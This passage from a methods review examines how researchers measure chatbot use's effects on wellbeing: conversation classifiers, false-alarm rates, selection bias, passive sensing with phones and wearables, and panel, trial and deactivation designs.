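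Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, built 25 of them for a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Five broad classifiers look for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and possible dependence on the chatbot. The other 20 look for specific signs, such as a user asking for support or the chatbot calling the user by a pet name. The process works like this:

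1. The model reads the conversation and answers the five broad questions.
2. If it answers yes to one, it also answers the specific questions linked to that category. Otherwise it skips them, which saves computing time.
3. For each specific question, the model answers "yes", "no" or "unsure".
4. The researchers calculate what share of each person's conversations received each label.

Phang and colleagues applied these classifiers to more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations without anyone reading them. They compared randomly chosen users of a voice feature with "power users", who had been among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. The classifiers flagged power users' conversations more often, and a small number of people accounted for a large share of the emotional signs.

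When a study chooses people by their heaviest day, it may include someone who reached the top 1,000 during one bad week and then returned to normal. The group's average use will therefore tend to fall afterwards, even if nobody has changed their habits. Researchers can avoid this by selecting people from one month's records and starting to measure them in the next month.

The researchers also offered users a short survey and linked its 4,076 responses to their accounts. Power users were slightly more likely than the others to consider ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes in its voice or personality. These answers describe people's relationship with ChatGPT, not how their lives are going. People chose whether to respond, and the survey appeared only on the website, although the voice feature had started out on phones.

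### How far to trust the labels

A label can be wrong because the classifier misread the text, or because the text doesn't reflect how the user feels. Researchers need a separate check for each.

To check a classifier, researchers compare its answers with those of human readers. Phang and colleagues did this with a small set of internal examples, and describe the results as a guide to general patterns rather than a precise account of single conversations. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues compared an automated judge with experts and found that it agreed with the majority of them in 83.3% of cases. Kappa was 0.667, which implies that guessing would have matched the majority about half the time. But that judge rated how chatbots behaved in simulated conversations, and a chatbot's flattery is probably easier to recognise than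 a person's growing dependence.

When a problem is rare, a classifier can agree with human readers almost all the time even though most of the conversations it flags are false alarms. If 100 of 100,000 conversations show dependence, a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99 will correctly flag 90 of them and wrongly flag 999 others. It will agree with human readers 99% of the time, but only about 8% of the conversations it flags will show dependence. Researchers should therefore have people read random samples of both flagged and unflagged conversations, without telling them which are which. Reading only the flagged ones would not reveal the cases the classifier missed.

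Long conversations can also make heavy users look worse off than they are. Many classifiers check each message and flag the whole conversation if any message triggers them. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of ordinary messages, it will flag about 5% of ordinary conversations with 10 messages and 39% of those with 100. Heavy users may well have longer conversations, in which case they would be wrongly flagged more often than light users, which is a differential error. Phang and colleagues recognised the problem, ran an analysis that adjusted for length, and had the classifiers judge each ChatGPT conversation as a whole.

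Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will always find one. They should let it answer that nothing is notable. The appendix also warns that Claude's summaries of groups of conversations sometimes overstate safety problems, partly because its instructions encourage it to describe harmful behaviour clearly.

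Checking whether a label reflects the user's state is harder, because human readers see the same text as the classifier. On Character.AI, "I have nobody left" may be a line spoken by a character. Zhang and colleagues found romantic or intimate role-play in 68.0% of the sessions people shared, and note that some apparent companionship is part of a story. Anthropic excluded fiction writing from its 2025 analysis of emotional conversations with Claude and counted role-play only if the user had sent at least four messages, according to Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025). Such rules are sensible, but the measured amount of emotional use depends on which ones are chosen.

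Phang and colleagues report that their labels correlated with users' survey answers. This is some evidence that the labels reflect more than users' writing style, but researchers can't then use the labels as an independent check on those answers. A better test would compare the labels with a measure separate from both, such as a partner's count of sleepless nights.

### Text that the chatbot helped to shape

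People write differently depending on how a chatbot answers them. If it asks how they are feeling, they will probably mention their feelings more often. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who used warmer versions of a chatbot felt more comfortable sharing personal information with it.

A text classifier can register greater openness as greater distress. Suppose that 20% of people in each arm of a trial are lonely. A warm chatbot gets half of them to mention it, while a cold one gets a quarter. The classifier will find loneliness in 10% of the first group and 5% of the second, so the warm chatbot will seem to have doubled loneliness. Disclosure caused the same problem in alcohol trials, but researchers there could correct for it with a blood test.

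Conversation text can also make a user seem happier than he is. A chatbot that keeps congratulating him on his progress may draw cheerful replies, and a classifier run on the whole conversation may count the chatbot's optimism as his. Phang and colleagues reduced the risk of confusing the two by using separate classifiers for users' messages and the chatbot's, but this doesn't remove the chatbot's influence on what the user writes next.

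A company may also change the chatbot in the middle of a study. In Anthropic's survey sample, obvious flattery fell from 8% of women's conversations in the spring to 1% by September, and from 2.6% to 0.5% of men's. If users had also written less about their struggles by September, the reason might have been a change in Claude rather than in their lives.

Researchers can reduce the circularity by analysing only the first message of each session, which the user writes before the chatbot has replied, though earlier sessions may still have influenced it. Text written elsewhere is safer. For example, every participant, including those who don't use a chatbot, could answer the same question each month with a short account of the past week.

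Text also misses harm that people never write about. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of more than a million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. In their own deactivation trial, 84.4% of participants said they used AI mostly for productivity, yet giving it up for two weeks reduced their loneliness. Some asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI. A classifier looking for signs of loneliness in conversations about work tasks would probably have found none.

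### Whose conversations researchers can study

Outside researchers usually have to ask people to share their chat histories, and most people don't. Of the 1,131 Character.AI users surveyed by Zhang and colleagues, only 237 (21%) shared theirs. Those with the most embarrassing or painful conversations may be the least willing to share them.

Even a moderate difference in users' willingness to share their histories can distort the results. If 200 of 1,000 users have had distressing conversations, and 10% of these 200 share their histories while 24% of the other 800 do, the researcher receives 20 + 192 = 212 histories, about the same share as in the Character.AI study. Distressing conversations appear in 9% of the shared histories, compared with 20% of all 1,000. They can also be overrepresented, as they were in the collection of chat logs from people who believed a chatbot had harmed them or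 a relative.

Zhang and colleagues had survey answers from everyone, both people who shared their chat histories and people who didn't. Researchers with similar data can check whether the two groups differ in loneliness, age or time spent on the chatbot. Similar answers are reassuring, but the groups' conversations could still differ. More people might take part if software on their own computer labelled the conversations and sent the researchers only the totals. Researchers could also let people delete individual conversations first, as long as they record how many each person removed.

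AI companies have the conversations of everyone who uses their products. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that outside researchers must rely on analyses that companies choose to publish or on public collections of chats, which contain more casual use. In a pilot that year, Anthropic ran studies designed by groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations. The researchers chose the questions and could publish results that Anthropic didn't like, but they received only summaries and counts.

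This protects privacy but rules out most of what a study of wellbeing over time needs. Each study drew a new random sample, so nobody could follow one user from March to September or compare a user's conversations with their answers to a questionnaire. The system also dropped any group of conversations below a minimum size, so it could miss a rare but dangerous pattern. After its privacy review, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum substantially.

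Users can often give researchers data that the company can't. If participants consent, they can download their own data at the start and end of a study, and researchers can link it to their questionnaires, informants' reports and sleep records. Researchers can then follow the same people over time, although those who agree to share their data may differ from those who don't.

### Choices with a real cost

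People can tick a box saying they would miss a chatbot without giving anything up. If they have to give up time or money to keep using it, their choice is better evidence of how much they want it.

Kirk and colleagues ended their month-long trial with such a choice. Participants could finish at once or spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI. The 44% who said goodbye had reported much more sadness about their conversations ending than the others had (65.6 against 35.9 on a 0–100 scale). The choice therefore supports what people had reported about their attachment.

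The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single one (2.02 times, with a 95% interval of 1.74 to 2.33). The proportion of people who said goodbye differed by less than that. If 44% did so after a month (odds of 44 to 56), halving the odds gives about 28% after a single conversation. The researchers recruited the two groups separately instead of assigning people at random. Participants may have said goodbye more often after a month because they had become attached, or because leaving without a word seems ruder after 20 conversations than after one.

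On average, people were no more likely to say goodbye to a warm chatbot than to a cold one. Goodbyes were most common with moderately warm versions, but also fairly common with the coldest. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. Perhaps some had hoped for a friendly word and didn't get one. Saying goodbye can express affection, politeness or curiosity, so it is a crude measure of attachment, and it doesn't directly measure whether the person's life is going well.

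Money allows a finer measurement. A researcher could find out how much each person would need to be paid to give up chatbots for a week:

1. The participant sees a list of payments, from $5 to $100, and accepts or refuses each one.
2. A computer picks one payment from the list at random.
3. If the participant accepted that payment, they stop using chatbots for a week and receive the money once their logs confirm it. If they refused it, they carry on as usual.

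Because the computer sets the price, participants can't get more money by exaggerating how much they need. If the amount someone demands to give up the chatbot rises from $30 in March to $60 in September, they probably want or need it more. But a smoker might also demand a high price to give up cigarettes, and so might a programmer whose job has come to depend on a coding agent. Comparing the price with changes in sleep, work and social life would help show whether the person benefits from the chatbot.

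### Tests of skill without AI

Anthropic's capability question did not distinguish people who had lost skills from those who merely felt less capable. Researchers can test for the difference by giving participants similar tasks with and without AI at the start of a study and again six months later. Suppose a programmer's unaided score falls from 70 to 60, while her score with AI rises from 80 to 90. She has lost some skill but can get more done with AI, so she could honestly describe herself as either more or less capable.

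ImpactBench gives some reason to look for such losses. Across its simulated conversations, chatbots did worst on learning and skill development, where they showed the desired behaviour in 45.9% of evaluations and avoided undesirable behaviour in only 16.3%. These figures describe chatbots' behaviour, and researchers would need to test people to find out whether anyone learns less as a result.

A fair test has to allow for practice, since people often do better the second time. Researchers should use different tasks of equal difficulty each time and include a comparison group that takes the same tests. They should supervise the part done without AI, because otherwise some participants will use a chatbot. They should also pay for correct answers so that people make an effort. The tasks should match what the person does, since someone who has never written code can't lose the ability.

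Participants can also predict their unaided scores beforehand, so that the test measures how well they judge their own abilities. If chatbot users become more overconfident over six months and the comparison group does not, chatbot use may have damaged that judgement. With random assignment, this result would be the kind of direct evidence that trials of mood and sycophancy have so far failed to provide, although it would concern only skill and not mood.

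### Markers of wellbeing and markers of use

Some markers directly record part of a person's functioning. A message sent at 3 a.m. shows that someone was awake at that hour, whatever they think of their sleep. Other markers need a further assumption before they reveal anything about wellbeing:

| Marker | What it shows | What it can indicate about wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Number of messages or active days | Amount of use | Nothing without other evidence |
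| Messages late at night | That someone was awake and using the account | Lost sleep, if the person gets up at the usual time |
| Messages sent in hours set aside | Failure to keep to a plan | Loss of control, if it happens repeatedly |
| Signs of distress in text | What the user chose to write | Low mood, if the label matches evidence from outside the chat |
| Saying goodbye, or refusing payment to stop | How much the person values or needs the chatbot | Little, since people also want things that harm them |
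| Score on a task without AI | Unaided skill | Part of functioning at work or in study, if the person needs that skill |

Researchers should compare each person's late-night messages with that person's earlier pattern and working hours, because a night nurse who chats at 3 a.m. on her break isn't losing sleep. They should also decide which markers they will count as harm before seeing the data, because logs can yield dozens of possible measures. If a researcher tests 20 measures that have no connection with wellbeing, on average one will appear significant at the 5% level by chance.

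A fall in use is especially hard to interpret. A woman who sends 200 messages a week in May and none in June may have made new friends, switched to another chatbot or gone into hospital.

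## Passive sensing with phones and wearables

Data from the woman's phone or a wristband could help tell these explanations apart. If her phone is now at a new address two evenings a week, she may have made friends, and if it has stayed in one building for ten days, she may be in hospital. Passive sensing means collecting data on sleep, movement, speech or social contact from a phone or wearable without asking the person anything. Unlike a usage log, it covers the hours when someone isn't using a chatbot.

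No published study appears to combine passive sensing with chatbot use. Even *Living with AI Companions*, which surveyed people twice, measured their wellbeing with a questionnaire. The evidence on sensing comes mainly from students and psychiatric patients.

### From raw signal to claim

Suppose researchers want to claim that a chatbot is making a man depressed. If they rely on sensing, the claim depends on five steps:

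1. A sensor takes readings. His phone records its GPS position every few minutes.
2. Software turns the readings into a feature, a summary of his behaviour. It treats the place where the phone spends most nights as his home and counts the hours he is there each day.
3. A model combines this feature with others, such as sleep and steps, often over two weeks. It has learned from other people which combinations go with depression.
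4. The model predicts his state, for example a 70% chance that he is depressed.
5. The researchers attribute that state to the chatbot.

Any of these steps can go wrong. The user may have left his phone in a drawer, or he may be staying home because he has a new baby. Researchers can avoid some of the errors by stopping at the second step and reporting the behavior itself. "He fell asleep at 2:40 a.m. on average" describes part of his wellbeing and requires no model of depression.

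| Feature | Usual source | How directly it bears on wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Time of falling asleep, hours slept | Wristband, or gaps in phone use | Directly, since sleep is part of functioning |
| Steps and active time | Phone or wristband | Fairly directly, though an injury or a new commute also changes them |
| Calls, other people's devices nearby | Call log, Bluetooth | Partly, since they suggest contact but not whether it was welcome |
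| Time at home | GPS | Indirectly, since it may mean withdrawal, remote work or a sick child |
| Variety of places visited | GPS | Only as a correlate, since visiting more places isn't a benefit in itself |
| Typing speed | Keyboard software | Only as a correlate, since it also depends on age and the phone |
| Screen time and unlocks | Phone | Indirectly, and using a chatbot increases them by itself |

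*OAK-Mind* (Ji, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that sleep and physical activity appear in the diagnostic criteria for depression. Mobility and phone use are linked to depression only by correlational research, and the correlations tend to be weak. *GLOBEM Dataset* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) contains phone and Fitbit data collected from 497 American students over four years. Short sleep and frequent unlocking of the phone at night were the features most strongly linked to depression scores, though a correlation above 0.1 was enough to rank them highest.

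Sleep estimates need particular care in chatbot research. *Machine learning for passive mental health symptom prediction* (Adler, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used data in which students' sleep had to be estimated from when their phones were locked. That method would count someone chatting at 3 a.m. as awake but someone lying in the dark worrying as asleep, so chatbot use would appear to reduce sleep even if both people slept equally badly. A wristband avoids most of this problem because it doesn't depend on phone use.

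### How accurate the predictions are

The best figures come from studies of wearables and depression. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance of Wearable Device–Based Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Depression*, reviewed 16 studies and calculated a pooled sensitivity of 0.89 and specificity of 0.93 for detecting depression. But 11 of the studies used the same public dataset, most of them with the same 55 people, and for the pooled figures each model was tested on data from the same study that produced it. Only two studies tried to predict episodes of depression, and specificity fell to 0.65 in those.

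Predictions are much worse in larger and more varied groups. *Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools* (Adler, Stamatis and colleagues, 2024) used smartphone data from 650 adults across the United States to predict who would score as depressed on a questionnaire. The best model had an AUC of 0.55, meaning that it ranked a randomly chosen depressed case above a randomly chosen healthy one 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *Beyond Detection* (Adler, Yang and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with an AUC of 0.81 in an earlier study of undergraduates at one location.

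Larger models have not solved the problem. *OpenMHC* (Schuetz, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared several models on data from 11,894 users of a heart-health app. The best overall was a foundation model, which first learns general patterns from a large amount of unlabelled data. Compared with a simple linear model, it reduced errors by 27% for vital signs and blood tests but by only 1.6% for mental wellbeing (95% interval −4.2% to 7.2%). The comparison slightly favoured the linear model, because only it was given people's age, sex and body mass index.

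Sensing might add most in bipolar disorder, where people often fail to recognise mania. *Passive Monitoring for Detecting Hypomanic Symptoms in Bipolar Disorder* cites research in which fewer than a quarter of patients recognised that they had ever had a manic or hypomanic (mildly manic) episode, while over 80% recognised past depressive ones. *The Dynamics of Mood in Bipolar Disorder* describes a study by Jakobsen and colleagues in which an algorithm flagged unusual wrist movement about 11 days before depression and 16 days before hypomania. *Day-to-day variability in activity levels detects transitions to depressive symptoms* followed 127 people for an average of just over a year and found that erratic activity gave an earlier sign of depression than changes in sleep or mood. However, early warnings are of little use if the algorithm also raises many false alarms. Some of the studies are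 also tiny. *Using Wearable Device and Machine Learning to Predict Mood Symptoms* (Wu, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) had 24 participants.

In schizophrenia, researchers mostly look for breaks in a person's usual routine that might precede a relapse. Vecchio, Mifsud and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic digital phenotyping in schizophrenia-spectrum disorders*, reviewed 142 studies with 6,294 patients and found that some models for predicting relapse reached an AUC of 0.8. *Psychotic relapse prediction via biomarker monitoring* describes a study by Cohen and colleagues in which 20 of 76 patients relapsed. Anomalies in their phone data were about twice as common in the month before a relapse as at other times, but only 13 of the 188 anomalies were linked to a relapse. *Biomarkers for Predicting Clinical Deterioration in Schizophrenia-Spectrum Disorders* reports a similar doubling in a study of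 60 patients. The similar results suggest that the change in behaviour is real but far too common at other times to identify a relapse by itself.

### New people, new years and new phones

A model that works in one group may fail in another. In the most thorough test of this, Xu and colleagues tried 18 algorithms for detecting at least mild symptoms on student data from each year from 2018 to 2021. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for the algorithm that did best within a single year and the one that did best overall across years. Random guessing would score 0.50.

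| Test | Best within a year | Best across years |
|---|---|---|
| Same people, later in the same year | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| A year left out of training | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Trained before the pandemic and tested after it began, or the reverse | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Same people, different year | 0.49 | 0.57 |

The algorithm that looked best at first did no better than guessing on data from another year. Students' lives had changed, with daily steps falling by nearly half after the 2020 lockdown, but that can't be the only reason. People's habits are also distinctive. A simple model trained on 50 days of each person's data could match a new day to the correct set of records, out of 705, 46% of the time. A model trained on someone's first eight weeks of data may therefore learn that this person tends to score as depressed, without learning what depression looks like in anyone else.

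The 650-person study found that the behaviours that predict depression also differ between groups. The model's AUC was only 0.46 among unemployed people and among those from families earning less than $20,000. As an example of how such errors can arise, Adler and colleagues note that younger people use their phones more, so a model that treats heavy use as a warning sign may rank a healthy 25-year-old as more at risk than a depressed 65-year-old. Such a model could also overestimate the risk for a healthy person whose phone use has risen because they started using a chatbot.

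Training models on more varied data seems to help a little. A 2022 study by Adler and colleagues combined data from 61 people with schizophrenia and 48 students, collected two years apart with different apps and generations of phone. Models trained on both groups were more likely than models trained on one to predict symptoms better than a simple average. But the two original studies had asked similar enough questions about only two symptoms, sleep quality and stress.

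Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSRL*, trained a language model to describe two weeks of sensor data in words and then predict symptoms from that description alone. On data from years left out of training, its average error for depression was 1.22 points on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 1.26 for the best earlier method. When they trained it on a different study with other devices, its error rose to 1.43, while the earlier method's rose to 3.19. This is progress in making a model work across sensing systems, but errors of more than a point are still large on this scale.

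### One model per person

If people differ so much, a model fitted to each person might do better than a general one. A fair test compares sensing models with a baseline that uses no sensors and predicts that each person will feel as they usually do. In *Incremental Value of Smartphone Sensing for Monitoring Momentary Affect Intensity in Adults*, a study of 133 adults, each person's average explained 40% of the variation in negative mood and 36% in positive mood. General sensing models did significantly worse.

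Many claims for personal models don't include a test of whether sensor data predicts mood better than the person's average mood alone. *Comparing personalized and population-based models for predicting momentary negative affect* describes two earlier studies that had apparently good results but didn't include this test. In one of them, predicted and observed hourly mood correlated at about 0.59.

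*Before You Scroll Again* (2026) is perhaps the closest parallel to chatbot use. It used phone and smartwatch data from 21 people to predict which social media sessions they would regret. For people not in the training data, the AUC was 0.54 with phone data and 0.57 with smartwatch data. Models fitted to individuals averaged 0.70 with phone data, but for only five of the 21. Regret is also self-reported, and a personal model must be trained on many of these reports.

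### Models trained on people's own answers

Most models that predict wellbeing are trained on questionnaire answers, so they predict how someone would answer. Xu and colleagues used depression questionnaires, and so did the study of 650 adults. *Smartphone-Based Digital Phenotyping Across Health Conditions* reports that even in schizophrenia, most studies of negative symptoms, such as reduced motivation, treated patients' momentary self-reports as the truth.

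Suppose that people who sleep six hours a night typically score 8 on a depression questionnaire, but heavy chatbot users with the same sleep and symptoms score 5 because they have become worse at noticing how they feel. A model trained to predict these users' scores from their sleep data will learn to predict 5, and researchers who use it to check the users' answers will wrongly conclude that the answers are accurate.

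A model trained on people who don't use chatbots would predict 8 and reveal the gap. But the gap wouldn't show whether the users' reports were wrong, because the users might really feel better than other people who sleep six hours. They might be staying up for fun while the others lie awake worrying. Standard scoring would also count the three-point difference as an error in the model, so a model that detected hidden depression would look less accurate than one that missed it.

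Newer methods can work without training on many other people's answers, but they still depend on questionnaires. Ji and colleagues gave general-purpose language models a person's sensor data from two periods at least 50 days apart, along with that person's first questionnaire. The models classified the person's depression or anxiety as improved, unchanged or worse, and did about as well as or better than models trained on many other people's answers. But the researchers scored the results against a second questionnaire, so a response shift between the two questionnaires would have counted as a real change.

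Clinicians' ratings are a better target because a clinician can notice things the patient doesn't mention, though the ratings still depend partly on what the patient says. They are also scarce. In the review by Liu and colleagues, 11 studies used a clinician-rated depression scale, but ten of them relied on the same public dataset. Vecchio and colleagues found no study that tracked sensor data against repeated clinician ratings of schizophrenia symptoms. *Biomarkers for Predicting Clinical Deterioration in Schizophrenia-Spectrum Disorders* does describe one, a study of only 38 participants by Garyfalli, in which heart rate and movement were associated with more than 740 monthly ratings.

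Hospital records depend even less on patients' own accounts. Salom, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Phenotyping of Behavioral Instability*, monitored 92 psychiatric patients in Madrid and tried to detect 40 relapses that clinicians had recorded, including hospital admissions, emergency visits and self-harm. The AUC was 0.83, far above the 0.55 for questionnaire scores in American adults. But the researchers chose the model's settings using the same 40 relapses they tested it on, so it would probably do worse on new ones. A severe relapse may also disrupt someone's routine more than moderate depression does, which would make it easier to detect.

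Health records also miss some relapses, because a relapse appears in them only if someone notices it and the person reaches care. A model trained on hospital admissions could learn to detect relapse in people whose families act quickly but miss it in people who live alone and rely on a chatbot for company.

### Why most alarms are false

When few people are in trouble, most of a model's alarms will be false, just as with classifiers that look for rare problems in conversations. Take 10,000 chatbot users, of whom 2% are in trouble, and a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%:

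- In trouble: 200 people, of whom the model flags 160.
- Not in trouble: 9,800 people, of whom the model wrongly flags 980.
- True alarms: 160 / (160 + 980) = 14%.

Even with the accuracy that Liu and colleagues calculated (0.89 and 0.93), only 21% of the alarms would be true. Daily monitoring produces more false alarms, because each day is another chance for one. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the model that Salom and colleagues tested detected about 16 of the 40 relapses. If the 5% rate applies to each day, as the model's daily risk estimates suggest, 92 patients followed for an average of 123 days would produce about 565 false alarms, and fewer than 3% of all alarms would be true.

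False alarms also distort comparisons between groups. If a chatbot doubled the share of people in trouble from 2% to 4%, the same model would flag 11.4% of the comparison group and 12.8% of the chatbot users, so the doubling would look like a small increase. A harmless chatbot could look worse than this harmful one if late-night chatting made some healthy users look unwell. If that lowered the model's specificity among users to 88%, the model would flag 13.4% of them, even though only 2% were in trouble.

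### What to collect

Researchers can test whether a chatbot makes people lose sleep by comparing the average time of falling asleep between a trial's groups, without predicting any individual's state. A sensible minimum is sleep times and daily steps from a wristband, and perhaps hours at home from a phone. Each extra signal adds another chance of a false positive and another permission that participants may refuse. In the Madrid study, usable data covered 77% of the observation period for steps, 53% for sleep and 38% for presence at home.

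Participants should start wearing the wristbands at least two weeks, and preferably four, before they first use the chatbot, so that researchers can compare each person with their own earlier pattern. Four weeks give a fair picture of weekends, when the students in Xu and colleagues' study slept longer and travelled further. Existing users have no baseline from before the chatbot, so researchers can record only how these users live with it before a deactivation experiment.

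Missing data can look like inactivity. Apple's HealthKit, which stores health data on iPhones, doesn't record whether someone sat still or left their watch on a table, so Schuetz and colleagues had to write rules to guess which had happened. Salom and colleagues distinguished a true zero, such as no steps on a phone that was still sending data, from a day when the phone sent nothing. Data can go missing when a battery dies, an app loses a permission or the phone can't connect. If long chatbot sessions drain people's batteries by 11 p.m., the heaviest users' phones will record the fewest late nights.

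People also stop taking part. In the heart-health study, which people joined by simply downloading an app, half the participants contributed about a week of data or less. Xu and colleagues paid students up to $245 a year and collected an average of 78 days of data per student.

Phones and their software change during a study. If an update changes how a watch detects sleep, everyone who installs it may seem to start sleeping differently on the same day. Researchers comparing two groups should give both the same model of wristband, record every software version and have the app send a daily signal that it is still working. They should also check how much data is missing from each group before they compare anyone's sleep.

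### Privacy and consent

Location data can reveal where someone lives, worships or sees a doctor. Salom and colleagues' app sent summaries such as distance travelled, rather than raw sensor data, to the clinical monitoring system. Chatbot researchers could go further by having the phone calculate hours at home and then delete the coordinates. Removing names isn't enough to protect privacy, because Xu and colleagues could recognise many people from daily summaries using a simple model. They released only the summaries, and only to approved researchers.

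Some sensors also collect information about people who never agreed to take part. Bluetooth scans detect other people's devices, and the apps in the schizophrenia and student studies that Adler and colleagues used in 2022 detected when conversations took place, though not what anyone said. A chatbot study usually needs neither. Participants should be able to refuse or switch off any single sensor without leaving the study, and researchers should tell them that sleep and location data can suggest a mental illness they haven't disclosed.

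Participants also need to know whether anyone will act on the data. If nobody will look at it until the study ends, the consent form should say so, because someone wearing a wristband may assume that a doctor is monitoring the data. If researchers plan to respond to alarms, a trained person should first make a tactful call to ask how the participant is. With only 14% of alarms true, about six in seven calls would go to people who were not in trouble.

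## Comparison groups, timing and dropout

Researchers need a comparison group to estimate how a chatbot affects its users' sleep. A wristband, however accurate, can't record how much users would have slept without the chatbot. Suppose that new users average 7.4 hours a night in September and 7.0 in December. If similar people who don't use chatbots go from 7.4 to 7.1 over the same months, the chatbot accounts for only 0.1 of the 0.4 hours lost.

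*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) included a comparison group partly to allow for seasonal changes. The researchers asked 89 people to talk to an assigned chatbot about social and emotional matters for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks, while 60 others used AI as usual. The first group became much more attached to AI. But they rated the chatbot they had been using, while the comparison group rated AI in general. People may feel more attached to one chatbot than to AI as a whole, so some of the difference between the groups could come from the question. A comparison group is most useful when it answers the same questions as the main group on the same dates.

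Researchers have mainly used three designs to study chatbots over time:

| Design | What researchers compare | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | The same people, months apart | How use and wellbeing change over a year or more, and in what order | Whether use caused the change |
| Assigned use | People given a chatbot and people given another version or another activity | The effect of starting, or of one version over another | The effect of years of voluntary use |
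| Deactivation experiment | Existing users who stop and existing users who carry on | The effect of stopping for a few weeks | Whether stopping simply reverses what use has done |

### Panels

Folk and Dunn surveyed adults in four English-speaking countries every four months for a year (*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, 2026). Of the 2,149 people who answered at least one survey, 979 answered all four (Hedrih, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2026). People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes in the next. Those whose social use had increased also tended to feel more isolated four months later.

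This order of events makes it less likely that loneliness simply drives chatbot use, but it doesn't rule out a common cause. A man who loses his job in March might talk to a chatbot more in April and feel isolated by August, when his former colleagues have stopped calling. Folk and Dunn asked about major events such as moves and breakups, but no such list can cover everything.

The result also depended on the questionnaire. Emotional isolation was measured with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict a significant loss of connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that people's sense of social connection is more stable. The link with isolation may also have been a chance finding, or chatbot users may have come to use the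 word "isolated" differently. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

*Living with AI Companions* followed Character.AI users for about 12 months. Its main finding, that sustained use goes with lower wellbeing, depends heavily on the second survey. After adjustment for earlier wellbeing and later use, there was no significant direct link between how intensively people used chatbots at the start and how they felt a year later (−0.03). The association was indirect, through their use at follow-up, which they reported in the same survey as their wellbeing. That survey was also the only one to measure time spent with other people. Someone who had become unhappy for another reason could have withdrawn from friends and turned to a chatbot, and the model would produce much the same results. A third survey would help by letting researchers measure use, social contact and wellbeing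 in that order.

Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey. Most of the others could not be contacted, because 59.5% of the original group were no longer active on Prolific, the website that had recruited them. Of the roughly 478 people who could still be contacted, about nine in ten took part. This dropout is less worrying than 743 refusals would be, but it could still bias the results, because people may leave a site for paid surveys when their lives change, for example when they find a full-time job.

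Those who returned for the second survey had started with lower wellbeing and had used chatbots less intensively. Average agreement with "I am satisfied with my life" fell from 4.99 to 4.41 between the surveys, about a third of a standard deviation. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of that drop was related to chatbots, and some of it could reflect who returned.

The researchers tried to adjust for dropout with a Heckman correction, which uses people's first answers to estimate their chance of returning, then adds a term based on that chance to the main model. The correction works best with a variable that affects whether people return but has no connection with their wellbeing. The strongest predictor of returning was the number of approved tasks on a person's Prolific record. People who do many paid surveys may also spend more time alone, so this number may be too closely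 connected with wellbeing for the correction to work well.

### Assigned use

Random assignment removes the problem of common causes, because on average it spreads job losses and breakups evenly across the groups. In a trial that Zhao and colleagues cite, Fang and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks. Some typed and others talked to one of two voices, and the researchers also varied whether the conversations were personal, impersonal or open-ended. The researchers could therefore compare voice with text, or personal conversations with open-ended ones.

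The trial by Fang and colleagues can't show whether using ChatGPT is better than not using it, because every participant used it. People who used it more each day were lonelier and socialised less, but participants chose how much to use it beyond the required minimum. Lonely people may have talked to it for longer, so this result is no stronger evidence than a panel study would give.

The comparison group's activity also matters. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment in which Dunn and colleagues randomly assigned university students to interact with a supportive chatbot, interact with a student they didn't know, or write a journal. Loneliness fell most among those paired with a student, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. With only a chatbot group, researchers could have credited the chatbot with a change that writing a few paragraphs a day would also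 have produced.

Trials that introduce people to a chatbot are also limited to new users. Someone who has relied on ChatGPT for three years may have changed in ways that a month-long trial can't reproduce. Zhao and colleagues add that such trials will get harder to run as more people start using AI.

### Giving up AI for two weeks

Zhao and colleagues instead took AI away from people who already used it. Their experiment ran in two rounds between May and July 2026:

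1. They recruited Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, had done so for at least a month, mainly browsed with Chrome and would give up AI for $40 a week.
2. After a first survey, they divided these people by how heavily and how long they had used ChatGPT. Within each division, they randomly assigned people to stop for 14 days (306 people) or for one day (319).
3. About a week later, a browser extension began blocking 36 AI services. It also checked each person's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, which includes those on a phone.
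4. Participants answered surveys about 3, 7, 10 and 14 days into the break. On the other days they reported their mood, how many people they had met, and how long they had socialised and worked.
5. Two weeks after the break, they answered a final survey, and some shared their ChatGPT usage data.

The extension could not block or detect the use of another company's assistant on a phone, so the researchers relied on participants to report those lapses. Among those who completed the survey at the end of the break, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group had fully complied.

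The table gives the differences between the two groups in standard deviations. A positive figure means a higher score in the two-week group.

| Outcome | During the break | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | −0.16 |
| Mood | Not significant | 0.08, not significant |
| In-person interactions | 0.18 | Not measured |
| Social support | 0.10 | Not measured |
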